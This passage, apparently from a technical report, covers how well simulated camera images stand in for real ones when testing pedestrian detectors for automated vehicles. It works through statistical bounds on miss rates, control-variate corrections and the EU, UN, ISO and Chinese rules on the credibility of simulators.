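4. Make the same map for the other version of the scene, average both maps over a 16 × 16 grid, and take the mean squared difference. A small value means that the model relied on similar parts of the two images.

Safaei and colleagues trained ten image generators to produce pictures in the style of Virtual KITTI and compared the pictures with KITTI photographs, using 96 pairs from three scenes. They tested three fixed models, which predict steering angle, drivable area and lane lines. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with evidence distance. The last column of the table compares the distances with those from a second explanation method, which measures how sensitive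 the output is to each pixel.

| Model | Correlation, 96 pairs | Correlation, 60 pairs from held-out scenes | Correlation between the two explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

On the held-out scenes, output agreement was almost no help in predicting the evidence distance. But a measure that was mostly noise would give the same result, so Safaei and colleagues checked that theirs responds to a known difference. They trained one copy of the steering model to steer using a patch added to the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. Both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output, but the evidence distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. This is good evidence that the measure works for the steering model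 when the difference is large, but a similar check on the other two models failed.

A bigger problem is that, for steering and lane lines, the two explanation methods barely agree on which images have a large distance, so a team can't trust the distance for any one image or generator. The drivable-area result is the most convincing because the methods agree there.

The generators were also poor substitutes for a good simulator. The drivable areas in the two versions had an average IoU of only about 0.45, so the experiment is of little use for judging simulators whose outputs match well. Images that seemed faithful in appearance and output but had a large evidence distance made up 14.8% of cases, compared with 13.5% expected by chance.

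None of the three models is a box detector. A tester could adapt the method to one by using the confidence of one pedestrian's box as the number s. But if the detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no box, and so nothing for the method to explain. Misses are the errors a tester most needs to understand in a safety test.

There is now less reason to hope that the measure can also improve a simulator. In 2025, Safaei and colleagues adjusted a generator's settings to reduce the evidence distance and reported small improvements on held-out images for all three models. In 2026, they retrained whole generators to reduce this distance and found no significant gain over a generator trained without that goal. They changed both the type of calibration and the test, so they can't tell which change explains the different results.

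### From a heat map to a list of causes

An engineer can't tell what to repair from a difference between two maps alone. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, October 2026) therefore uses a segmentation network to divide each image into 19 classes, such as road, building and sky, and averages the counterfactual map within each class. Comparing these averages shows which classes gain or lose influence in simulation. The steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky in Virtual KITTI 2 than in the photographs, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. An engineer could therefore start by checking how the simulator draws the sky.

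The list is least reliable for small objects. On a KITTI image, each cell of the 16 × 16 grid is about 78 pixels wide and 23 high, so the distant pedestrian of 12 by 30 pixels would cover an area only a fifth the size of a cell. The November paper therefore warns that the values for people, riders and traffic lights are noisy, and these classes matter in a safety test.

Safaei and colleagues set the pass mark at the distance that 90% or 95% of the simulator's own calibration pairs stay below, so a bad simulator gets a lenient mark. This is fine for noticing that a software update has made things worse. For judging whether the simulator is good enough, the distance between two photographs of the same scene would be a better reference. Even then, Safaei and colleagues advise that a large distance can be a reason to reject or inspect simulated evidence, but a small one is not enough to certify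 that the simulation is safe to rely on.

### Choosing a measure by the claim

A team can choose its measure in five steps:

1. Write down the claim, the objects that matter for it and the conditions it covers.
2. Photograph some scenes twice, to find out how much the detector's results differ without any simulator.
3. Pick the measure from the table and set the acceptable difference before looking at the results.
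4. Apply it to scenes that played no part in building or tuning the simulator.
5. Repeat the comparison whenever the detector or the simulator changes.

| Claim | Measure | What the result has to show |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | Safety consequence in that scene | The detector makes the same error in at least one real image |
| Detector A is better than detector B | Simulated minus real score on paired objects, for each detector | The two errors differ by less than the simulated gap between the detectors |
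| Night is worse than day | The same difference for each condition, or the contextualised comparison if pairing is impossible | The two errors differ by less than the simulated gap between the conditions |
| The miss rate is x | Simulated minus real miss rate in each condition, plus the share of real objects with a simulated match | Small errors in every condition and a high share |
| No unacceptable failure exists | Share of real misses that recur in simulation | Nearly all of them recur |

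For example, if detector A misses 4% of simulated pedestrians and detector B misses 7%, A also has a lower miss rate on real pedestrians unless the simulator raises B's miss rate by at least 3 percentage points more than A's.

Image scores can still save work in all five cases. Once a team has confirmed that a poor LPIPS score goes with poor agreement for its own detector and renderer, it can use the score to find badly rendered images and render them again. Deleting those images instead could make the test too easy, because scenes that are hard to render may also be hard for the detector.

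## Bounding the real failure rate with simulated and real tests

A team that has compared its detector on a few hundred matched scenes still has to allow for chance in the choice of scenes before claiming that the real miss rate is below some limit. Simulation helps with this much less than one might expect from the number of simulated scenes.

### No misses in n tests

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all pedestrians, and a team tests it on n independent encounters. The chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

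(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.0%. A detector with a higher miss rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed. Thoroughness matters in detector tests too, because a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian can't be counted as a miss if the labellers also overlooked that pedestrian.

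The formula requires independent encounters, so near-identical frames from one video count as far fewer trials than there are frames. Suppose the 300 images show ten pedestrians in 30 frames each, and the detector finds a pedestrian in either every frame or none, depending on the pedestrian's coat. The test then contains ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Even if the images show 300 different pedestrians, filming them all on one evening means they share street lamps and drizzle, so the encounters should come from many days and places.

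Splitting a test by condition also weakens the bound. With ten conditions and 30 clean encounters in each, every condition has a bound of 9.5%. Averaging these gives 9.5% overall, although the 300 encounters pooled together support a bound of 1.0%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism in this way. A team that needs a 1% bound in each condition needs 300 clean encounters in each.

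### The mileage argument

For very rare failures, the formula requires more driving than most developers can do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies it to deaths on US roads, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

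That assumes nobody dies during the test. Estimating the same death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with that fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and listed simulation among the methods that could supplement it.

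Waymo, the largest operator, has now driven nearly 200 million driverless miles and could reach 275 million. But the calculation is valid only if every mile tests the same system, so strictly speaking, miles driven with an earlier version of the detector don't count toward the total for a new one.

The calculation also ignores everything the developer knew before the driving began. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in it. Suppose a new version causes either 0.2 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and then drives 30 million miles without a death. A team that initially put the chance of the worse rate at 10% can now lower it to 2.6%, but a team that started at 50% can only lower it to 19%. The same driving therefore supports a much stronger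 safety claim if earlier evidence has already made the worse rate unlikely. Simulated tests can provide such evidence, but how much they contribute depends on how well the team has checked the simulator.

### A million simulated encounters and 300 real ones

Imagine that every real encounter has a rendered copy. Each real miss then either recurs in the copy or doesn't. The misses that recur can't be more frequent than simulated misses as a whole, so

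real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate at which simulation detects and reality misses.

Suppose the detector misses nobody in 1,000,000 simulated encounters, and in 300 matched pairs it never finds the pedestrian in the simulation but misses them in reality. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, the team can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7. The simulated miss rate is then at most 0.0004%, and the rate of dangerous disagreement at most 1.2%. The bound on the real miss rate is their sum, about 1.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the 300 pairs.

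Simulating more encounters, even a billion, would not change this figure. To reach a bound of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 37,000 pairs without a dangerous disagreement. A single dangerous disagreement among the 300 pairs would raise the current bound to about 1.8%.

The simulation has contributed nothing here. If the detector misses nobody in the simulated half of the pairs, and the real and simulated results always match, it has also missed nobody in 300 real encounters, and those alone give a bound of 1.0%. Simulation improves the bound only when the detector fails fairly often and the simulator reproduces the failures. Suppose the detector misses 20 of the 300 real pedestrians, and all 20 misses recur in simulation. The real tests alone give a bound of about 10%. If the detector also misses 6.7% of pedestrians in the million simulated encounters, the combined bound is 7.9%.

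This assumes that the team draws the pairs at random from the operating conditions and that the simulated encounters follow the same mix. Pairs filmed by day don't bound the miss rate at night. Some real encounters are also hard to rebuild in simulation. If the team drops the 5% of encounters for which it has no suitable 3D model, such as people in costumes, the bound rises from 1.2% to about 6%, because the detector could miss every one of them.

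*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues more generally that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. It proves that a simulator can predict the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion and still be wrong about a second policy that does something the simulator doesn't model. The same applies to detectors, so the team has to run each new version on both halves of its pairs again.

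### Correcting the simulated average

A team that wants an estimate of the miss rate, with a margin of error, can get more out of simulation. It runs n matched pairs and k further simulated encounters, takes the simulated average and adds the mean difference between real and simulated results in the pairs:

estimate = (average of the k simulated results) + (average of real − simulated over the n pairs).

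The second term removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased. The price is noise. With many simulated encounters, the variance of the estimate is about the same as for the score difference in a matched comparison (σ_r and σ_s are again the standard deviations of real and simulated results, and ρ is their correlation):

(σ_r² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_rσ_s) / n.

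An estimate from real tests alone has a variance of σ_r²/n. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correction reduces this variance only when ρ is above 0.5, and increases it when ρ is below 0.5.

Multiplying every simulated result by a weight β solves this. The variance becomes (σ_r² − 2βρσ_rσ_s + β²σ_s²)/n, which is smallest at β = ρσ_r/σ_s. Inserting that value leaves

(1 − ρ²) σ_r² / n,

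so the fraction 1 − ρ² of the real-only variance remains. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The table assumes equal standard deviations and unlimited simulation.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left without weighting | Variance left with the best weight | Real tests that 100 pairs replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% | 196 |
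| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 526 |

For example, suppose a detector is tested on 400 pairs and misses 40 pedestrians in reality and 32 in simulation, with 24 missed in both. The correlation between real and simulated misses is 0.64, and the best weight is 0.71. In 100,000 further simulated encounters, the miss rate is 7%, compared with 8% in the pairs, so the pairs seem to contain slightly too many hard scenes. The estimated real miss rate therefore falls from 10% to 10 − 0.71 × (8 − 7), or 9.3%. Its standard error falls from 1.5 to about 1.15 percentage points, the same as 676 real tests would give without simulation.

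When misses are rare and equally frequent in both versions, the correlation ρ is roughly the share of real misses that recur in simulation. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires a simulator that reproduces about nine in ten real misses. If the pairs contain no real miss, the team can't estimate the correlation and must use the 3/n bound.

### Results with imperfect simulators

In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues used control variates to combine real drives with reconstructions of them. They also derived the variance for limited simulation. With n pairs and k additional simulated drives, the factor 1 − ρ² becomes 1 − ρ²k/(k + n). For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 additional simulated drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would. With unlimited simulation, the same pairs would have matched the precision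 of well over 10,000 real drives, so more simulation would have helped a great deal in this case.

The method barely helped for a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. The correlation between its simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They equate the gain with 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%.

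Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, applies the same kind of correction to a machine-learning model's predictions. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) treated a simulator as the model. Their robot arm picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and they made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 by how far the robot got in the task. They drew 60 pairs at a time and added hundreds of simulated objects.

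| Robot controller | Correlation in the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General model, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General model, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The general model did well from all three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences among them. A very good detector would pose the same problem, because it would have few misses for the simulator to predict.

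With a correlation of 0.72, simulation should ideally save about half of the real trials. It saved fewer, probably because Badithela and colleagues used the unweighted difference and an interval that is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores. Their caution has some justification, because when they used one simulator in place of reality to check the answers, the control-variate intervals from *Sim2Val* contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

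The experiment also confirms that the pairs limit how narrow the interval can get. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. The method requires the real and the additional simulated objects to come from the same population, but Badithela and colleagues took the additional ones from a separate library of 3D models, which they filtered to resemble the real set. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the estimate will be too high, and the 60 pairs don't reveal this.

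Two methods from 2026 do not need paired simulated and real tests. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulations, older software versions and data from other regions to predict the result of a real test. It then corrects the average prediction with real tests held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in driving and robot tasks. A detector team could use its archive of earlier versions this way, but the real tests used for the correction must still come from the operating conditions.

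*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to set the stakes of imaginary bets on real test results. For every candidate miss rate μ, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ before each real test. The result y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore rule out every μ for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. The stakes depend on the simulators' averages and variances, and simulators that predict the real results well get more weight. A bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid, and the interval remains valid whenever the team stops testing.

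In robot tests and artificial data, this narrowed the interval by an average of 52% compared with nine other methods, and by 32% with 30 or fewer real tests. It is less clear how much of that narrowing a detailed simulator would provide, because in the two studies that replayed earlier robot tests, the "simulators" were invented distributions with a range of averages and variances, not simulations of the robot.

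Betting can't give a tighter bound than the zero-failure formula either. If the detector misses nobody, even the largest permitted bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ) per test. For the wealth to reach 20 after n tests, (1 − μ)ⁿ must then be 0.05 or less, which is the same condition as in the zero-failure formula.

### Conditions without real pairs

None of these methods helps in conditions where the team has no real tests. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in snow, and all 300 clean pairs come from other weather. Without further assumptions, the detector could miss everyone in snow, so the bound on the overall miss rate is about 6%. Applying the dry-weather correction to snow would only hide the lack of real tests there.

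Such a correction can fail badly, as it would have at the Dutch junction that Fokkinga and colleagues filmed. For the large detector, the real miss rate was lower than the simulated one by 2 percentage points by day, 4 points in daytime rain and 15 points on a dry night. A team without footage of rainy nights might have assumed that the effects of rain and darkness on the gap add up. It would then have subtracted 17 points from the simulated miss rate of 33% and predicted a real rate of 16%, but the real rate was 35%.

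Rare events cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a hypothetical developer who builds simulations from 100 million miles of recordings and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are 50 such kinds of event, about 18 will be missing from the recordings, and together those 18 will occur about once every 5 or 6 million miles.

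To say anything about untested conditions, researchers have to make assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- **A limit on the gap.** *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) first derives bounds for a perfectly accurate simulator, then widens them by an assumed sim-to-real gap. Chen and Weng point out that such a bound is valid only if the assumed gap is right.
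- **Smoothness.** *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a guarantee for every state of a controlled system by limiting how fast the gap can change from one state to the next. For a detector, a team might assume that the gap grows by at most 1 percentage point for every 10 metres of lost visibility. Nobody knows whether that still holds in fog denser than any it has filmed, and there is no obvious distance between rain and snow.
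- **A statistical model of the gap.** *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) fits a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios behave similarly, to a small number of real runs. It uses the model to look for failures that the simulation does not show. Far from any real run, the prediction depends almost entirely on what the modeller assumed at the start.
- **Separate parts.** *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) measures the error of each subsystem and calculates how the errors combine. This avoids testing the whole system in reality, but still needs real measurements of each part. The paper acknowledges that its bounds are looser than safety applications typically require.

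*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between simulation and reality in N random situations and takes the largest value. Testing 300 situations gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of new situations have a larger gap. This is the zero-failure bound again, and it holds only if the new situations are drawn in the same way as the old ones.

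A team can at least calculate how wrong its assumption would have to be to make the claim false. Suppose the claim is an overall miss rate of at most 1%, snow makes up 2% of encounters, and real tests limit the miss rate in all other weather to 0.6%. The claim then holds as long as the detector misses no more than about 20% of pedestrians in snow. If the simulator predicts a 4% miss rate in snow, the real rate would have to be more than about five times as high to make the claim false. If snow made up 20% of encounters, the limit would fall to 2.6%, below the simulator's prediction, and the team would have to film in snow or exclude it from the operating conditions.

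## What regulators and standards require of simulated evidence

A team that has bounded its detector's miss rate must still convince an authority that its simulator is trustworthy. In the EU, this happens during type approval, when a national authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves.

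Manufacturers may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must run or witness a minimum set of real tests. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, but the test description doesn't specify the light or the dummy's clothing. If the operating conditions include untested weather or light, the manufacturer must show by other means that the vehicle drives safely, and simulation is an obvious way to do so.

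### The EU's credibility assessment

Before an authority accepts simulated results, it assesses the credibility of the virtual test environment (the "virtual toolchain" in the regulation). The assessment defines what the manufacturer may use the environment for. Cameras appear in this part of the regulation only as one kind of sensor model that a manufacturer may validate, so the third column of the table applies the general requirements to a camera.

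| Part | What the manufacturer must do | Example for a simulated camera | What the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Store every version used for approval, trace results to versions, train staff | Record the renderer, camera settings and image processing behind each test image | How to organize the work |
| Scope and assumptions | State the test's objective, the simulator's limits and the required fidelity | State whether the simulator can replace real tests in rain or headlight glare | The required fidelity and the tolerated difference from reality, with reasons |
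| Verification | Look for coding errors, estimate numerical errors, find the most influential settings | Check whether more rays per pixel change the detector's boxes | The methods |
| Validation | Compare simulated and real results | Compare detection rates in matched scenes | The measures, the scenarios and the pass mark |
| Uncertainty | Estimate the uncertainty in inputs, settings and model structure, and its effect on the result | Calculate how the miss rate changes if the headlights are 20% dimmer than assumed | The size of the safety margin |

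For a detector, the manufacturer's freedom to choose how to validate the simulation matters most. The regulation lists detection rate as a possible measure, which suits a detector well, but doesn't require it. The manufacturer can validate the camera model, the camera together with the simulated surroundings, the whole system, or any combination of these. A manufacturer that compares only the whole system with reality may overlook errors that cancel each other out, such as coats that are too light and noise that is too strong.

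A simulator's validation scenarios must be sufficient to show that it will perform the same way in other scenarios, but no one can be certain of meeting this requirement. For example, at the Dutch junction that Fokkinga and colleagues filmed, the simulator overstated the large detector's miss rate by day, in daytime rain and on a dry night, but slightly understated it on a rainy night.

The rule on staff competence is unclear. It states that the authority may not "substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this requires the authority to form its own view, but the drafters may have meant that it must not overrule the manufacturer.

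The uncertainty requirement is useful because it covers the structure of the model. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. For a renderer, a manufacturer could compare rasterization with path tracing, and a cautious one would use the higher of the detector's two miss rates.

### What the guidance adds about cameras

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) is voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It lists eight camera effects to consider: lens distortion, dark corners, noise, bloom around bright areas, automatic exposure, flare, depth of field and exposure time. It also suggests chart tests for colour, noise, sharpness, flare and distortion. The list describes noise only as added white noise, and omits noise that increases with light, rolling shutter and demosaicing.

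The worked example covers lane markings, not pedestrians. The team first validates the camera model, then measures the contrast between marking and road in real and simulated images, and then runs the lane detection software on synchronized real and simulated recordings. The team sets a minimum performance for each condition, from ideal to the worst in which the system still has to work, for example the 95th percentile. In conditions worse than that, any performance is acceptable.

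The same procedure could work for pedestrians, but contrast would be a poor measure at dusk. In the earlier example of a dark pedestrian in front of a wall, halving the exposure leaves their contrast unchanged, but noise then makes the pedestrian harder to see. A simulator without noise would pass a contrast test at both exposures and still make the pedestrian too easy to detect.

Ciuffo and colleagues also describe statistical tests that assume the simulator is accurate unless the data show a significant difference. Such a test is easier to pass with less data. Suppose a detector misses 12% of real pedestrians and 4% of simulated ones. With 50 of each, that is 6 misses against 2, and a standard test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.14). With 500 of each, the same difference is highly significant. An equivalence test avoids this problem because the team has to show that the whole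 confidence interval for the difference lies within a tolerance set in advance, such as 2 percentage points.

The guidance is stricter about extrapolation. Manufacturers should state the range of conditions in which they have compared the simulator with reality, and how far the intended tests go beyond it. They should also validate the simulator on scenarios they did not use to calibrate it.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe two scoring systems from other fields for summarizing credibility. NASA developed one after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The other rates six categories, such as code verification and model validation, from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, mean and highest scores. The lowest score matters most, because a simulator with perfect scores in five categories and 0 for validation still has a mean of 2.5, even though nobody has properly compared it with reality.

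### The 2026 amendment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted in March 2026, left the credibility assessment unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking systems, as a step towards lifting their limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

One of the new tests is relevant to detectors. The tester places objects in the car's path that are hard for its sensors to detect, such as ones with a uniform surface, weak contrast with the background or strong reflections. The authority sets the criteria for passing. Renderers also have trouble with reflective objects, so a manufacturer could rebuild each test in its simulator and check the simulated result against the real one.

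### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria". According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the GTR requires simulated, track and road testing, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions.

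Neither set of rules relies mainly on pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). An analysis by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the draft GTR sets no single performance threshold.

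In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London writes that the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) prescribes no level of fidelity but expects simulator quality in proportion to the risk. Manufacturers have to document assumptions, numerical errors and sources of uncertainty, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, and so has an interest in presenting simulation as indispensable. GlobalAutoRegs lists a change proposed in June that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

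The two sets of rules have different legal effects. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize each other's approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth object, so its status remains open until 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote.

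GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, a vote by the UN forum establishes a GTR, and each party then starts its own process for bringing all or part of it into national law. A party that can't do so gives written notice of the reason. The June vote therefore did not by itself require a US manufacturer to validate its simulator.

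The guidance for both sets of rules is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Under the draft, an assessor who finds a gap in the evidence can request more tests and vary the scenarios, as long as the toolchain can support the variations. If a simulator can't reproduce headlight glare, the assessor should therefore ask for a track test.

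In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation of Regulation 185 that would let the authority run its own confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability. Such tests could reveal that a manufacturer chose easy scenarios. But tests run in the manufacturer's simulator will repeat its rendering errors.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and China's mandatory standard

In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for assessing virtual test environments. It addresses credibility at three levels: the environment's performance, its development process, and its use. It does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models. A team that follows it may therefore still need separate evidence that its simulated camera has the right noise, blur and exposure. Chart tests and matched recordings can provide that evidence.

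China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the country's regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore have to present the same simulated results in more than one form.

### A simulated result in a safety case

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the draft GTR divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A simulated miss rate is evidence for a claim about the detector. That claim helps support a broader claim that missed pedestrians do not create an unreasonable risk, but the risk also depends on the tracker, the brakes and the traffic. The safety case also needs an argument that the simulator is accurate, because the miss rate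 is weak evidence if it isn't.

In a hypothetical test, the detector misses a pedestrian if it has not reported them by the time the car is 20 metres away. At 40 km/h, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, assuming firm braking and a half-second delay.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry, lit city streets at night, at up to 40 km/h, the detector misses at most 3% of pedestrians in or beside the lane. |
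| Real evidence | The detector misses 25 pedestrians in 1,000 recorded encounters. |
| Evidence about the simulator | In simulated copies of these encounters, it misses 20 pedestrians, including 16 of the 25. |
| Further simulated evidence | In 50,000 more simulated encounters, it misses 1.8%. |
| Argument | Correcting the real miss rate with the simulated results gives 2.3%, with an upper 95% limit of 2.9%. |
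| Assumption | The recorded encounters are a random sample of those the car will meet, and the simulated ones follow the same mix. |
| Objection | Nine of the 25 real misses do not recur in simulation, and they may have a common cause. |

Without the simulation, the real encounters would give an upper limit of about 3.3%, and the evidence would not support the claim.

An assessor should ask to see the nine misses that the simulator failed to reproduce. Suppose seven of them happened in glare from oncoming headlights. Of the 1,000 recorded encounters, 50 involved such glare, and the detector missed 8 of those pedestrians in reality but only 1 of the 8 in simulation. Its real miss rate was 16% in glare and 1.8% elsewhere.

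The overall result is still valid for streets where 5% of encounters involve glare. If the operator adds busier roads where the share is 15%, the real miss rate rises to about 3.9%, making the claim false. The simulated miss rate would barely change, because the simulated headlights hardly affect the detector. The team could exclude the busier roads from the operating conditions until it has improved the detector. Correcting the simulated headlights would make the test more accurate, but the detector would still miss the pedestrians.

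The assessor should also question the 3% itself. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit for whole vehicles of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing by driving that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. To convert such a limit into a miss rate, the manufacturer has to justify each of its assumptions about how often pedestrians are in danger, how long a miss lasts and whether another sensor detects them.

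### Process review or numerical thresholds

Regulators have good reasons to rely on process reviews. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator and use. A lane-keeping test on a sunny motorway and a pedestrian test at night need different things from a camera model. Manufacturers could also tune a simulator to meet a threshold, for example by adding noise until the overall miss rates match. A reviewer who sees the chart measurements and the history of changes might notice this.

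A simulator can pass a process review and still be inaccurate. For example, a manufacturer may keep careful records of every software version while the simulator renders a pedestrian's coat at the wrong brightness. If manufacturers set their own tolerances, one may also accept a gap between simulated and real miss rates that another would reject. With a fixed threshold, authorities could hold both to the same standard and would have a clear reason to refuse an inaccurate simulator.

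Whether a simulator meets a threshold can depend on how the threshold is applied. For the large detector at the Dutch junction, the average miss rate over the four conditions was about 23% in reality and 28% in simulation. The simulator would have passed a limit of 5 percentage points on the average difference. If the same limit had been applied to each condition separately, the simulator would have failed for dry nights, where the simulated miss rate was 15 points too high, and passed for the other three conditions.

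As a sensible compromise, regulators could prescribe the comparison but let the tolerance depend on the claim. Manufacturers would have to use an equivalence test to compare the detector's real and simulated miss rates in every condition they want to cover, and agree the tolerance with the authority before seeing the results. For example, if a claim allows a 3% miss rate and the simulator predicts 2%, the claim would be false if the real rate were more than 1 percentage point higher than predicted. Common measures would make such comparisons easier to review. London reports that a group at ASAM, a standards organization for vehicle development, is working on metrics for simulation quality.
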